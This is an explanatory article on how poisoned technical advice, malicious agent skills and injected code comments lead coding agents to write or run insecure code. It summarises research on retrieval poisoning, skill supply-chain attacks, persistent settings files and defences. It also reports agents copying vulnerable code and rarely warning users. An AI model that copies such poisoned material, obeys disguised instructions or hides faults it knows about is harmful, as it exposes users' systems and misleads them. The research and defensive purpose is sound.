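# Poisoned technical advice and coding agents

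## What poisoned technical advice is and how it reaches a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, edits files, runs commands and installs packages. It looks up much of what it needs in manuals, code examples, search results and forum answers, and some of that material is wrong. Poisoned technical advice is technical material that leads an agent to a harmful result by being false, insecure or misleading, without telling it to do anything. An attacker may have planted the material, or an honest author may have made a mistake.

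Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that lets website visitors download log files by name, and the agent copies a published example. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) gives two versions of such a function, each a few lines of Java. The sound version runs the requested file name through a security check, joins it to the location of the log folder and opens the file. The poisoned version has the same name, input and purpose, but omits the check. Both versions return ordinary log files, but the poisoned one also lets a visitor read other files on the server by sending a file name that contains steps up to a parent folder. This weakness is called path traversal, and it is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. If the agent copies the poisoned version, the programmer gets a working feature that leaves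 the server vulnerable, even though no one gave the agent a malicious instruction.

### From request to running code

Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* describes three phases of its coding agent's work, which blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's agent, Codex, in more detail. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message or asks to use a tool, such as one that lists a folder or opens a file. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a message for the user.

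In the log-file case, the model might first call a search tool and then open one of the results. The text of that page comes back as tool output, and the model's next input includes it along with the programmer's request. The model writes the function, and the program saves it to disk. The agent may then run the code or install a package that the page recommends. A package is reusable code that a developer installs by name from a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. As Bolin points out, the main output of such an agent is often the code it leaves on the machine, not its closing message. Each new prompt also begins with the entire previous one, so a page that the agent opened early stays in the input until the conversation grows too long and the program condenses it.

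Some systems do the looking-up before the model writes anything. Retrieval-augmented code generation means fetching relevant code or documentation and placing it in the model's input before it writes code. The store from which the system picks is its knowledge base. Gadey and colleagues describe the usual sequence. A retriever compares the user's query with every entry and returns a set of candidates, a re-ranker scores each candidate against the query and keeps the best few, and the model receives the query together with those few. In their notation

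y = LLM(q, E),

where q is the query, E the retrieved material and y the code that comes out. Whoever supplies part of E therefore influences y without touching the model. Builders of knowledge bases often fill them from public repositories and datasets, on the assumption that these are benign.

Poisoned advice can also reach an agent through skills, which are bundles of documentation and scripts for performing a kind of task, distributed through open marketplaces. Agents also read the documentation of packages the project already uses, and llms.txt files, a proposed format in which a website summarises its content for AI systems. An llms.txt file can name a package that nobody has registered. All this text arrives without reliable provenance, the record of where it came from, who published it and whether it has changed. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) divides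 the input into two regions, one that the developer wrote and one that came from elsewhere. The model receives both through a single channel unless an outside mechanism marks the border between them.

### Why a model copies what it has just read

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. When the input contains worked examples, the output tends to continue their pattern, even though the model's parameters have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is why retrieval helps. After reading a page of examples, a model can write correct calls to a library that was not in its training data.

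Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, trace the copying of harmful examples to the same ability. They add that coding agents strengthen the effect because they treat a skill's documentation as an authoritative reference for the code they write. This is an interpretation that their experiments don't isolate, but it fits the log-file case well. An agent can continue a pattern just as easily when it lacks a security check, and because the fault is an omission, no line of the example looks out of place.

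Models tend to copy retrieved examples, but Gadey and colleagues note that a model may instead ignore an example, repair it or find another way to do the task. Its response depends partly on what it has already learned about the weakness in the example, which is one reason results for one model do not carry over to another.

### False advice and injected commands

Poisoned advice is easy to confuse with prompt injection, which is text in outside material that tries to give the model orders as if it came from the user. In a clear instance of injection, Munir and colleagues placed comments in code files telling the model to write something insecure, then asked ten open-weight models of 3 to 13 billion parameters to complete the code. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks without such a comment.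 The ordinary tasks used different code, so the comment may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the models followed the directive. An insecure example of the older kind gives no orders. It contains the faulty code itself, so a scanner or a reviewer can at least look for the fault there.

The distinction matters because the best-known defences against injection do not work against poisoned advice. Developers train models to rank outside instructions below the user's, or they mark outside text so that the model treats it as data. A model can learn to disregard an order in a web page because it is out of place. But the agent already treats a code example as data, and the user may well have asked the agent to find one. A model that disregarded every outside order would still copy the faulty log-file function.

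Qu and colleagues found evidence that the difference matters in practice. They tested both kinds of skill on several combinations of model and agent software. In the best-defended combination, explicit malicious instructions never succeeded. Harmful code that looked like an ordinary documentation example got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, depending on the combination.

Nearly every manual contains lines on the borderline between advice and injection, because an install instruction ("install this package with this command") is grammatically a command. In Bolin's walk-through, for example, the agent opens a project's README file, and the text that enters the prompt begins with an npm install command. This is not an attack, since the line addresses any reader who wants to use the software. If it names the wrong package, it is false advice. Text becomes injection when it addresses the AI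 system specifically, or is made to look like the user's words, in order to get something done that the task did not call for.

This test does not settle every case. Qu and colleagues show a skill for editing presentations that includes, among notes on colour and content, an instruction to back up the document after every change using a bundled script, which sends the document to a stranger. Asking whether the instruction addresses a general reader doesn't help, because skills exist to direct agents, and the instruction reads like routine housekeeping. It is probably best to count it as an injected command disguised as advice, though other people will draw the boundary elsewhere.

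Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model is trained on so that the trained model misbehaves. In some attacks, it misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, a feature that switches on the planted behaviour. The attacker has to reach the training material, and the damage is stored in the model's parameters, so every copy of the model has it. Poisoned advice, by contrast, acts through the input. It affects the agents that read it while it is in their context, and once the page is corrected, it is harmless to the next reader. One bad page can do both kinds of damage if an agent reads it today and a company trains a model on it next year.

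### The precedent: developers and Stack Overflow

People copied insecure examples long before agents did. A magazine article by Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describes an experiment they first published in 2016. They gave 54 Android developers, most of them students, four short programming tasks, each with at least one secure and one insecure solution. Some participants could consult only Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, some only the official Android documentation, some only two books, and the rest anything they liked.

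| Source allowed | Solutions that worked | Of those, secure |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 67% | 18 of 35 (51.4%) |
| Official documentation only | 40% | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |
| Books only | 66% | 27 of 37 (73.0%) |

The Stack Overflow group produced more working solutions than the official documentation group, but the extra ones were insecure. Each group produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, compared with three from the documentation group. Participants who could choose their sources read a good deal of official documentation, but as time ran short they often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow, and their results were closer to that group's. *You Get Where You're Looking for* reports that only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow threads participants opened contained secure code.

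The laboratory result did not show how much of this code reached real products. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related snippets from Stack Overflow. They found such snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. One snippet, which switches off the check that an app is connecting to the right server, appeared in 180,388 of the roughly 196,000 apps with insecure code. All the other insecure snippets combined appeared in about 44,000. Most matches were to code in questions, code that people had posted because they needed help with it. Fischer and colleagues also concede that a match does not fully prove where the code came from, since the app and the forum post could share an older source. Readers had posted warnings under the most-copied snippet, and across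 the site developers copied insecure snippets that had warnings more often than those that didn't.

Such numbers go out of date. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six studies of the site on newer data, and four gave significantly different results. In one, the share of Python questions with an insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, while in C and C++ the proportion of vulnerable snippets rose. The cryptographic snippets that Fischer and colleagues had collected barely changed, with the site's users fixing nine of the insecure ones between 2016 and 2023.

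The log-file example has a real counterpart, in which bad advice apparently passed from people to models without anyone intending it. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) traced a short piece of JavaScript that serves files without checking the requested path. The oldest copy they found dates from 2010. A developer pointed out the fault in a comment in 2012. When another raised it in 2014, somebody tested the code and declared it safe, and when a third raised it in 2018, somebody else insisted that the critic had misunderstood the issue. The confusion probably arose because developers usually test such code with a browser or a standard command-line tool, which tidies up a suspicious address before sending it, so the attack never reaches the server. The code spread to a community-written Mozilla document, a Stack Overflow page with more than 758,000 views and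 several programming courses. Akhoundali and colleagues confirmed that 1,756 public projects were vulnerable by exploiting the flaw in each. They also asked several chatbots that are now old for a simple file server, and 76 of 80 answers had the fault. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 still had it. They conclude that the models had probably absorbed the pattern in training.

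### Three probabilities

For false advice to do harm, an agent has to read it, adopt it and get the result past whatever checks stand in the way. The probability of harm on a given task is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(advice is read) × P(adopted, given read) × P(not caught, given adopted).

"Adopted" means that the faulty code, command or package name appears in what the agent writes or does. "Caught" means that something stops it afterwards, such as a test, a permission prompt, a human reviewer, or static analysis, which automatically inspects code for known faults without running it. As an invented example, suppose an agent meets a poisoned page in 2% of the tasks where it could matter, copies from it in 80% of those cases, and the checks miss the fault 30% of the time. The chance of a bad result is then 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0048, or about one task in 200, so a firm whose agents do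 a thousand such tasks should expect about five bad results. If the agent met the page in only one task in 10,000 and the other two rates stayed the same, the firm should expect about one bad result in 40,000 tasks.

Many studies measure only one or two of these factors. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack had its intended effect, but that effect differs from study to study. Gadey and colleagues count a success only if the system retrieved the poisoned example and the model then reproduced the chosen weakness, so their rate covers reading and adoption together. In their most successful run, the system retrieved the poisoned example in all 85 cases and the model reproduced the weakness in 79. The perfect retrieval score should be read with caution because the experiment assumed that the victim had already added the poisoned source to its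 knowledge base and that nobody had inspected it, and each test query described the exact task the example was made for. A real attacker has to get the material into the knowledge base and guess what people will ask for.

Qu and colleagues explicitly assume that retrieval succeeds. Their rates begin with the skill already in the agent's input, and they measure whether the harmful code runs despite the model's training and the restrictions of the agent software. The rates therefore cover whether the agent adopts the advice and part of whether the harm is caught, but not whether the agent would read the advice in the first place. Munir and colleagues also start with the text in place, and caution that they have not measured the probability that a developer's assistant ingests it and acts on it, and that the developer then accepts and ships the code. Earlier studies of people also cover only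 some of these stages. Acar and colleagues controlled what participants could read and observed what they adopted. Fischer and colleagues counted the snippets that had survived into finished apps, but could not tell how many developers had read the same snippets and rejected them.

Measurements of the last factor mostly come from separate tests of scanners and reviewers. Munir and colleagues screened the insecure code that their injected comments produced. The best single detector missed about a third of it, and conventional static analysis missed considerably more.

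## Insecure code examples in retrieved material

Studies of retrieval-augmented code generation come closest to measuring how often false advice reaches a model and how often the model then follows it. The researchers control the knowledge base, so they can count how many poisoned examples are retrieved and how many of those the model copies.

### How a system picks its examples

Retrievers score the match between a request and an entry in different ways. One common method, BM25, compares words: an entry scores higher if it contains more of the words in the request, especially rare ones. Newer retrievers use an embedding model, which turns a piece of text or code into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the request's vector q and the entry's vector c:

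cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The system can compute the vectors for the whole knowledge base in advance, which keeps the search fast. A re-ranker processes the request together with each candidate, which is slower, so systems run it only on the retriever's shortlist.

Both steps measure relevance without testing the code. The two versions of the log-file function differ by only a few words, so a request for a function that downloads log files matches both about equally well.

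*CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often retrievers score the better version of a piece of code higher. It tested 23 retrievers on a benchmark of 42,725 queries and 134,907 code snippets in 11 languages, covering correctness, efficiency, maintainability and security. For security, each query has one secure and one insecure snippet that do the same job. In one pair, both functions create encryption keys, but one uses a default length of 2,048 bits and the other uses 1,024, which is now too short to be safe. If a retriever's scores were unrelated to security, the secure snippet would score higher about 50% of the time.

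The best retriever, Voyage-code-3, ranked the secure snippet higher in 57.5% of pairs in one security dataset and 69.6% in the other. OpenAI's large embedding model did so in 47.6% and 64.5%. In the first dataset, six of the 23 retrievers did worse than chance, although most of those six scored well on ordinary measures of relevance. Scores may be higher in the second dataset partly because its queries are a language model's summaries of the repaired code, and some of these summaries may mention the check that the insecure version lacks.

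Some retrievers accept instructions along with the query. Asking them for high-quality code, or even low-quality code, barely changed their preferences. But when Geng and colleagues trained two retrievers on pairs of good and bad code, the retrievers' preference for the good version improved by up to 20% to 30%, with little loss of relevance. Three small code models also wrote fewer vulnerable programs when given examples from a retriever trained this way.

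### One vulnerable example per request

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when someone adds vulnerable code to a knowledge base. They used 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each with a vulnerable version and a version in which developers had fixed the security flaw. The fixed versions made up the clean knowledge base, and the vulnerable versions were used to poison it. Four models then wrote requested functions with one retrieved example in the prompt, and a fifth model judged whether each result was vulnerable.

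In the first scenario, the attacker knows or can guess what the developer will ask for. The attacker adds the vulnerable functions that most resemble the request, without knowing which retriever the developer uses. The table gives the share of generated functions that the judge called vulnerable.

| Model | Embedding retriever, no poison | One poisoned example | Nine poisoned examples | BM25, no poison | One poisoned example |
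|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% |

The study's best-known figure is its worst result with a single poisoned example, in which 48% of CodeLlama's functions were vulnerable. With a clean knowledge base, 29% were vulnerable, so the poisoned example added 19 percentage points. Eight more poisoned examples added only five more points because the prompt had room for only one example.

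The increase might look modest, but the embedding retriever put the poisoned example into the prompt for only 38% of requests. If the other 62% stayed at the ordinary rate of 29%, the rate among the affected requests would be

(0.48 − 0.62 × 0.29) / 0.38 ≈ 0.79.

This rough estimate is probably too high. Lin and colleagues also report results for the requests that retrieved a vulnerable example, this time with five poisoned examples per request and both retrievers combined. Across ten common weaknesses, CodeLlama's rate ranged from 35% for unrestricted file uploads to 82% for missing authorisation checks.

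The BM25 results show that these figures are noisy. BM25 retrieved the poisoned example for only about 5% of requests, yet CodeLlama's vulnerable share rose by six points. Copying can hardly explain the whole increase, because about 95% of the prompts had not changed. The rest probably comes from variation in the models' output or in the judge's verdicts. When two of the researchers checked samples by hand, the judge was right in 72% to 84% of cases, depending on the language. Differences of a few points in the table may therefore be noise, but the increases of 16 to 19 points with the embedding retriever are too large to dismiss.

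BM25 was safer mainly because it often failed to find the right function. It ranked that function first for 14% of queries, compared with 79% for the embedding retriever, and the code that models wrote with its help was much less like the correct answer. Switching to a weaker retriever would therefore remove much of the benefit of retrieval along with the risk. The same trade-off appears when results are sorted by how closely the retrieved example matched the request. In the first scenario, 28% of the generated functions were vulnerable when the match was poorest and 53% when it was closest. Some of that increase occurred because the attacker chose poisoned examples that resembled the request, so close matches were more often poisoned.

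In the second scenario, the attacker does not know what anyone will ask. Lin and colleagues grouped the knowledge base into clusters of similar functions and added vulnerable code resembling the most typical members of each. Adding poison equal to 20% of the knowledge base, or about 2,400 functions, raised the vulnerable share of CodeLlama's output from 29% to 36% with the embedding retriever. The attacker had to add 9,642 functions to reach the model in 35% of cases, whereas one well-chosen function per request had reached it in 38%. Even with as much poison as clean code, the retriever returned a vulnerable example 42% of the time, close to what one would expect if it picked between the two at random.

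### Examples written to match a request

Gadey and colleagues altered sound functions so that each still did its original job but had a weakness they had chosen. An attacker who relies on existing vulnerable code is limited to the flaws it already contains. They made 85 such examples, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covering ten kinds of weakness, and gave each a comment falsely stating that the code was safe. They added these to a knowledge base of 12,053 repaired functions, so the poisoned examples made up 0.7% of the resulting 12,138 entries. Each request had only one poisoned counterpart, and the system retrieved it every time as one of the three examples it passed to the model.

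| Model | Attack successes without a defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

To get a baseline, the researchers replaced the poisoned examples with their sound originals and ran Code Llama again. Of its 85 answers, 25 (29%) still had the weakness in question. The poisoned examples therefore added 54 cases, an increase of about 64 percentage points. That is over three times the increase Lin and colleagues found for the same model, largely because the poisoned example reached the model every time in this test. The researchers did not report this control for the other two models, so the size of the effect on them is less certain.

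The effect varied a good deal between weaknesses. With poisoning, Code Llama's vulnerable answers rose from zero to ten out of ten for one kind of unchecked input in C, and from five to ten for path traversal. The smallest change was in deserialization, which means turning stored or transmitted data back into objects. This is dangerous when the data comes from an untrusted person, who may be able to make the program create objects that run harmful code. All three models reproduced this weakness in five of ten cases, and Code Llama had it in three of ten even without poison. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models often replace the unsafe method with one that accepts only an expected type of data. This fits the idea that a model is less likely to copy an insecure example when it has learned a standard safe alternative, but an increase from three to five in ten cases could easily be chance.

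The false safety comments had little effect. Code Llama reproduced the weakness in 77 of 85 cases without them and 79 with them. The faulty code itself accounted for nearly all of the harm, so an example containing the same mistake by accident would probably have been almost as harmful.

### Adding security advice to the prompt

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CodeGuarder, the defence in the table, which leaves the retrieved examples in place and adds security guidance beside them. The system builds this guidance from past vulnerabilities, recording what the affected code was for, why it was unsafe and how its developers fixed it. A model splits each request into smaller tasks, such as allocating memory and copying a string. The system looks up guidance for each task, then prioritises the guidance on the kinds of mistake that models make most often.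 For instance, if a retrieved example copies text into a fixed-size space without checking the length, the guidance might warn against the function it uses and suggest a safer one.

In its designers' own tests, CodeGuarder improved the share of secure code by an average of 20% with a clean knowledge base, and by 32% and 22% in two poisoning scenarios. It was less effective against poisoned examples written to match a specific request. For Code Llama, 84 of the 85 poisoned examples still reached the prompt, so nearly all the benefit had to come from the model not following them. Successful attacks fell from 79 to 60, still more than twice the 25 vulnerable answers the model gave without poisoning. Qwen, the only general-purpose model of the three, benefited most, with successful attacks falling by half. The guidance also increased the average task time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds. Other safeguards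 remove suspect examples before the model sees them or check the generated code afterwards.

### What changes outside the test conditions

The rates of 80% to 93% depend on requests that describe exactly the task each poisoned example performs. Exact wording is not essential. When Gadey and colleagues paraphrased all 85 requests, the system still retrieved every poisoned example and Code Llama reproduced 78 of the weaknesses. The task itself matters much more. The researchers also gave the system 50 programming tasks from another benchmark, chosen to involve the same kinds of weakness but not written with the poisoned examples in mind. A poisoned example reached the prompt in eight of the 50 cases, and six of those eight answers were vulnerable:

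8/50 × 6/8 = 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.12.

The model read a poisoned example for 100% of the matched requests but only 16% of the others. Once it had read one, it gave a vulnerable answer 93% of the time for matched requests and 75% of the time for the others. The 75% figure is six of eight cases, too few for a firm estimate, and some of those six answers might have been vulnerable even without the poisoned example. Still, the attacker's main difficulty seems to be predicting what people will ask for, which is easier for routine tasks that thousands of programmers request than for work specific to one company.

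The results also depend on which AI model judges whether an answer contains the weakness. GLM-5.1, which the researchers chose as the more precise judge, found it in 68 of Qwen's 85 answers, while a second, smaller judge found it in all 85. With the CodeGuarder defence, the rates were 40% and 61% respectively. Both sets of results show that the attack often works and that the defence helps, but they differ on how much. Neither judge ran the code to see whether an attack on it would succeed.

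The models were also small, with 9 to 16 billion parameters, and ran on a single laptop graphics card. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so they wrote each function without first working through the problem. They were not acting as agents that could inspect the surrounding project, run tests and revise their work. Leading systems in 2026 can do all of this, and it is reasonable to expect them to notice more faults, but the results for small models do not establish whether they do.

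### Insecure examples and insecure instructions

Munir and colleagues found rates of 77.4% to 92.3% for code with injected comments. These rates are similar to those for poisoned examples but measure something different, because all 700 test programs in the attack condition contained a comment asking for something insecure. No condition gave the models an insecure example without an instruction, so the study cannot show how often a model copies a bad example without being told to.

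The study doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction either. All the attack programs were web functions in which a visitor's input reached a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks used for comparison offered little opportunity for a security mistake. Isolating the instruction's effect would require using the same program twice and changing only the comment. In addition, the user asked the models to complete the part of the program that the comment marked, so a model that obeyed the comment was also following the user's request. The result is therefore weaker evidence that models obey instructions hidden in material the user never mentioned.

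The comments also had different functions in the two studies. In the poisoned examples, they made false claims about existing code, and removing them changed two of 85 results. In the study by Munir and colleagues, they described the insecure code that the model was supposed to write. It would be wrong to average the two sets of rates or to treat the higher ones as an upper limit for poisoned examples.

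### Frontier agents and insecure code in a project

There appears to be no published test of planted examples in a retrieval knowledge base on the leading models of 2026. The nearest substitute is an experiment in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) on insecure code already in the project an agent is working on. The researchers did not study deliberate poisoning, though they expect it to exploit the same mechanism. The rates may not carry over to retrieved examples, because programmers usually want new code to match the old, which may give an agent more reason to imitate its own project than an outside example.

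The experiment is still stronger than the earlier ones. It used full coding agents with reasoning switched on: Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and with Z.ai's GLM 5.3, and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers kept the task the same and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project, without embedding any instruction to write insecure code. They tested whether the resulting code was vulnerable by attacking it.

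The main test used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. For each task, the researchers removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory error and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary check or lacked it. When the check was missing, the share of each agent's answers that compiled and withstood the attack fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, averaging 35.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

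Those figures compare bad examples with good ones rather than with no example, so part of the gap comes from good code helping the agent. A second test separated the two effects. Three of the agents wrote 96 web applications from scratch, either alone or in a project with other finished applications that they did not need. Insecure applications in the project lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 points compared with working alone, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The total difference of 7.8 points is much smaller than in the first test. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that agents had to use the surrounding code to complete the C and C++ tasks but could ignore the other web applications.

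Relevance also mattered here, as neighbours with weaknesses that could not arise in the new application had little consistent effect. Agents mostly repeated the particular mistake they had seen rather than becoming generally careless, and one would expect a poisoned example that closely matches a request to have the same effect. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors that suggest a programmer's next change without being asked can similarly repeat insecure patterns from recent edits.

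User instructions changed how strongly the agents followed existing code. In the C and C++ tasks, asking them to match the project's style widened the gap in success rate between secure and insecure surrounding code to 39–55 percentage points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or giving a general security reminder, narrowed it to 11–32 points. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time when the surrounding code was secure, but 68% of the time when it was not. In the web tasks, the warning about copying bugs also reduced the benefit of good examples. The warning seems to have made the agents rely less on all existing code without helping them tell which parts were safe.

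The agents often had enough knowledge to avoid the mistake. Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review vulnerable answers they had just written, and the agents identified the specific bug in 64% to 76% of cases. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked why they had written the code that way. In about three-quarters of cases, the agents said they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison. The agents rarely mentioned the problem without being asked for a review. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three never did.

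## Documentation planted for agents to copy from

An insecure function usually does no harm until someone deploys the program that contains it, which leaves time for a test, a scanner or a reviewer to find the fault. But if a coding agent copies an example into a script and runs it, the effects are immediate, and the script can use the same files, passwords and network connections as the agent.

Copied settings can do lasting damage even if nothing harmful runs at the time. Many programs read their settings from text files. The one for pip, the standard installer for Python packages, sets which registries it uses. When Qu and colleagues let Codex work on poisoned skills without asking for approval, it wrote two files that changed where pip looks for packages and a third that put an access token into npm's settings. Codex's sandbox, which limits where the agent can write, allowed all three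 because such files normally belong in a project folder. The files stayed there after the session, so a later install could fetch an attacker's package even if a person typed the command.

This mainly affects the last of the three probabilities, the chance that nothing catches the harm. A review of the finished code can't stop a command that has already run. The remaining safeguards are the model's refusal, the limits in the agent software, and any checks someone made before publishing the material.

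### Who can publish, and who checks

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and SkillsMP. Installing a skill means copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. The agent can then use all its existing access to follow the skill's instructions and run its scripts.

An author can list tools in a skill's header so that the agent can use them without asking the user to confirm. The agent can still use tools that aren't listed. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill's files could do. About half of all the skills showed signs that they could run shell commands, and 13% that they could reach passwords or other credentials. Most of this access is probably legitimate, since only about one skill in 20 looked malicious. The figures come mainly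 from a language model's reading of the files, and the sample left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone uses.

Publishing a skill takes little effort. ClawHub, the public registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, accepts skills from anyone whose GitHub account is at least a week old. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that ClawHub scans skills after publication. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), one service looks for known malware, a scanner from NVIDIA looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions, and a language model judges five points, including whether a skill's abilities fit its stated purpose. SkillsMP, where Qu and colleagues counted more than 631,000 skills in March 2026, publishes no evaluations.

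OpenClaw warns its users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends mandatory security reviews and adds that marketplaces should state what a review establishes, because calling a scanned skill "vetted" claims too much. False documentation, for example, is hard to detect because a settings file that points to an attacker's registry has the same form as one that points to a company's private registry. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know who runs the address. Scanners are still useful, and one that Qu and colleagues tried flagged 90.7% of their test skills.

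Estimates of how many published skills are dangerous vary widely. *SkillTester* (2026) cites an audit by the security company Snyk that found critical problems in 534 of 3,984 skills (13%) and confirmed malicious content by hand in 76 (2%). *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports critical findings in up to 10.9% of skills on ClawHub, but almost none in the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. As *Context Matters* (2026) points out, a high share of flagged skills can mean either that many are malicious or that the scanner raises many false alarms. The confirmed numbers are much lower. Pandey and colleagues cite a study that collected 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 most suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious (0.16% of the collection). These counts include malicious skills of every kind, so they do not measure how many rely on poisoned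 examples.

### Harmful examples in 1,070 test skills

Qu and colleagues tested what agents do after loading such a skill. They wrote 81 harmful skills by hand and had Claude Opus 4.6 expand the set to 1,070. The harmful part was in a code example or a configuration template. The skills covered 15 categories of attack, and almost half were attacks on the package supply chain. The researchers ran every skill in eight combinations of model and agent framework, the software around the model. Each run began with an urgent request to process a file using the skill.

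They sorted the runs into three outcomes. In a refusal, the model declined or the framework stopped the task before any harmful code appeared. In the second outcome, the agent wrote the harmful code but did not run it. In the third, it wrote and ran the code. The two main measures are

bypass rate = (written only + executed) / all runs,

execution rate = executed / all runs.

| Framework | Model | Refused | Written only | Executed | Runtime error | Bypass rate |
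|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 81.9% | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 16.8% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.0% | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 22.0% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 56.4% | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 33.5% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
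| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 27.4% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 14.0% |

The earlier figures of 11.6% to 33.5% are bypass rates, while execution rates ranged from 2.3% to 27.1%. The execution rate is the better guide to immediate damage, because after a bypass without execution, a person could still notice the code before running it.

The lowest bypass rate is misleading. Codex with GPT-5.4 failed with a runtime error, such as a timeout, in 653 of 1,070 runs, and each of those runs counted as an attack that did not work. Among the runs that finished, the bypass rate was

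124 / (1,070 − 653) ≈ 0.30.

The same correction raises the rate for OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 from 27% to about 76%. Both corrected figures assume that the failed runs would have turned out like the others, which may not be true. In the six combinations with few errors, the published bypass rates range from 13.5% to 33.5%.

The classification of the results seems sound. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the runs, including its own, but two security experts independently checked a tenth of them and largely agreed with it. The researchers also repeated every apparent success at least three times and counted it only if most of the repeats succeeded. That rule removes chance successes but misses attacks that happened to fail the first time, so if anything it makes the rates too low.

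#### The model and the software around it

GLM-4.7 executed the harmful code in 2.4% of runs in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands. At the time of the test, OpenHands had no protective layer and relied on the model to refuse. Of the 290 skills that GLM executed there, 219 had ended in a refusal in Claude Code. An elevenfold increase with the same model and skills is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two frameworks differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show which feature caused it.

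Qu and colleagues conclude that a model with strong safety training makes the framework's protections nearly redundant, because only five of the skills that Sonnet 4.6 refused in Claude Code executed in OpenHands. Their totals fit this conclusion poorly, since Sonnet executed 25 skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands. If five of those 115 were refused in Claude Code, at most 25 executed there and at most seven ended in errors, then for at least 78 Sonnet wrote the harmful code in Claude Code but it didn't run. The framework therefore seems to have mattered for the strong model too, because some difference between the two, perhaps a permission check, determined whether the code ran after Sonnet had copied it.

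Some refusals are also weak evidence that the model recognised the danger. In one run counted as a refusal, GLM wrote that it lacked permission to read the input file, noted that the skill created settings files and did not process PDFs, and asked the user to clarify. Qu and colleagues see this as a sign that the model noticed a mismatch between the task and the skill. That may be right, but a user in a hurry might have granted the permission and let the run continue.

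#### Examples compared with plain commands

The researchers also tested plain-language orders to carry out the harmful action, but only on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. None of the 1,070 attempts led to execution, compared with 25 (2.3%) for the poisoned examples, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the orders were blunt, and Qu and colleagues concede that better-written ones might narrow the gap. The test doesn't establish that examples are the more effective attack in general.

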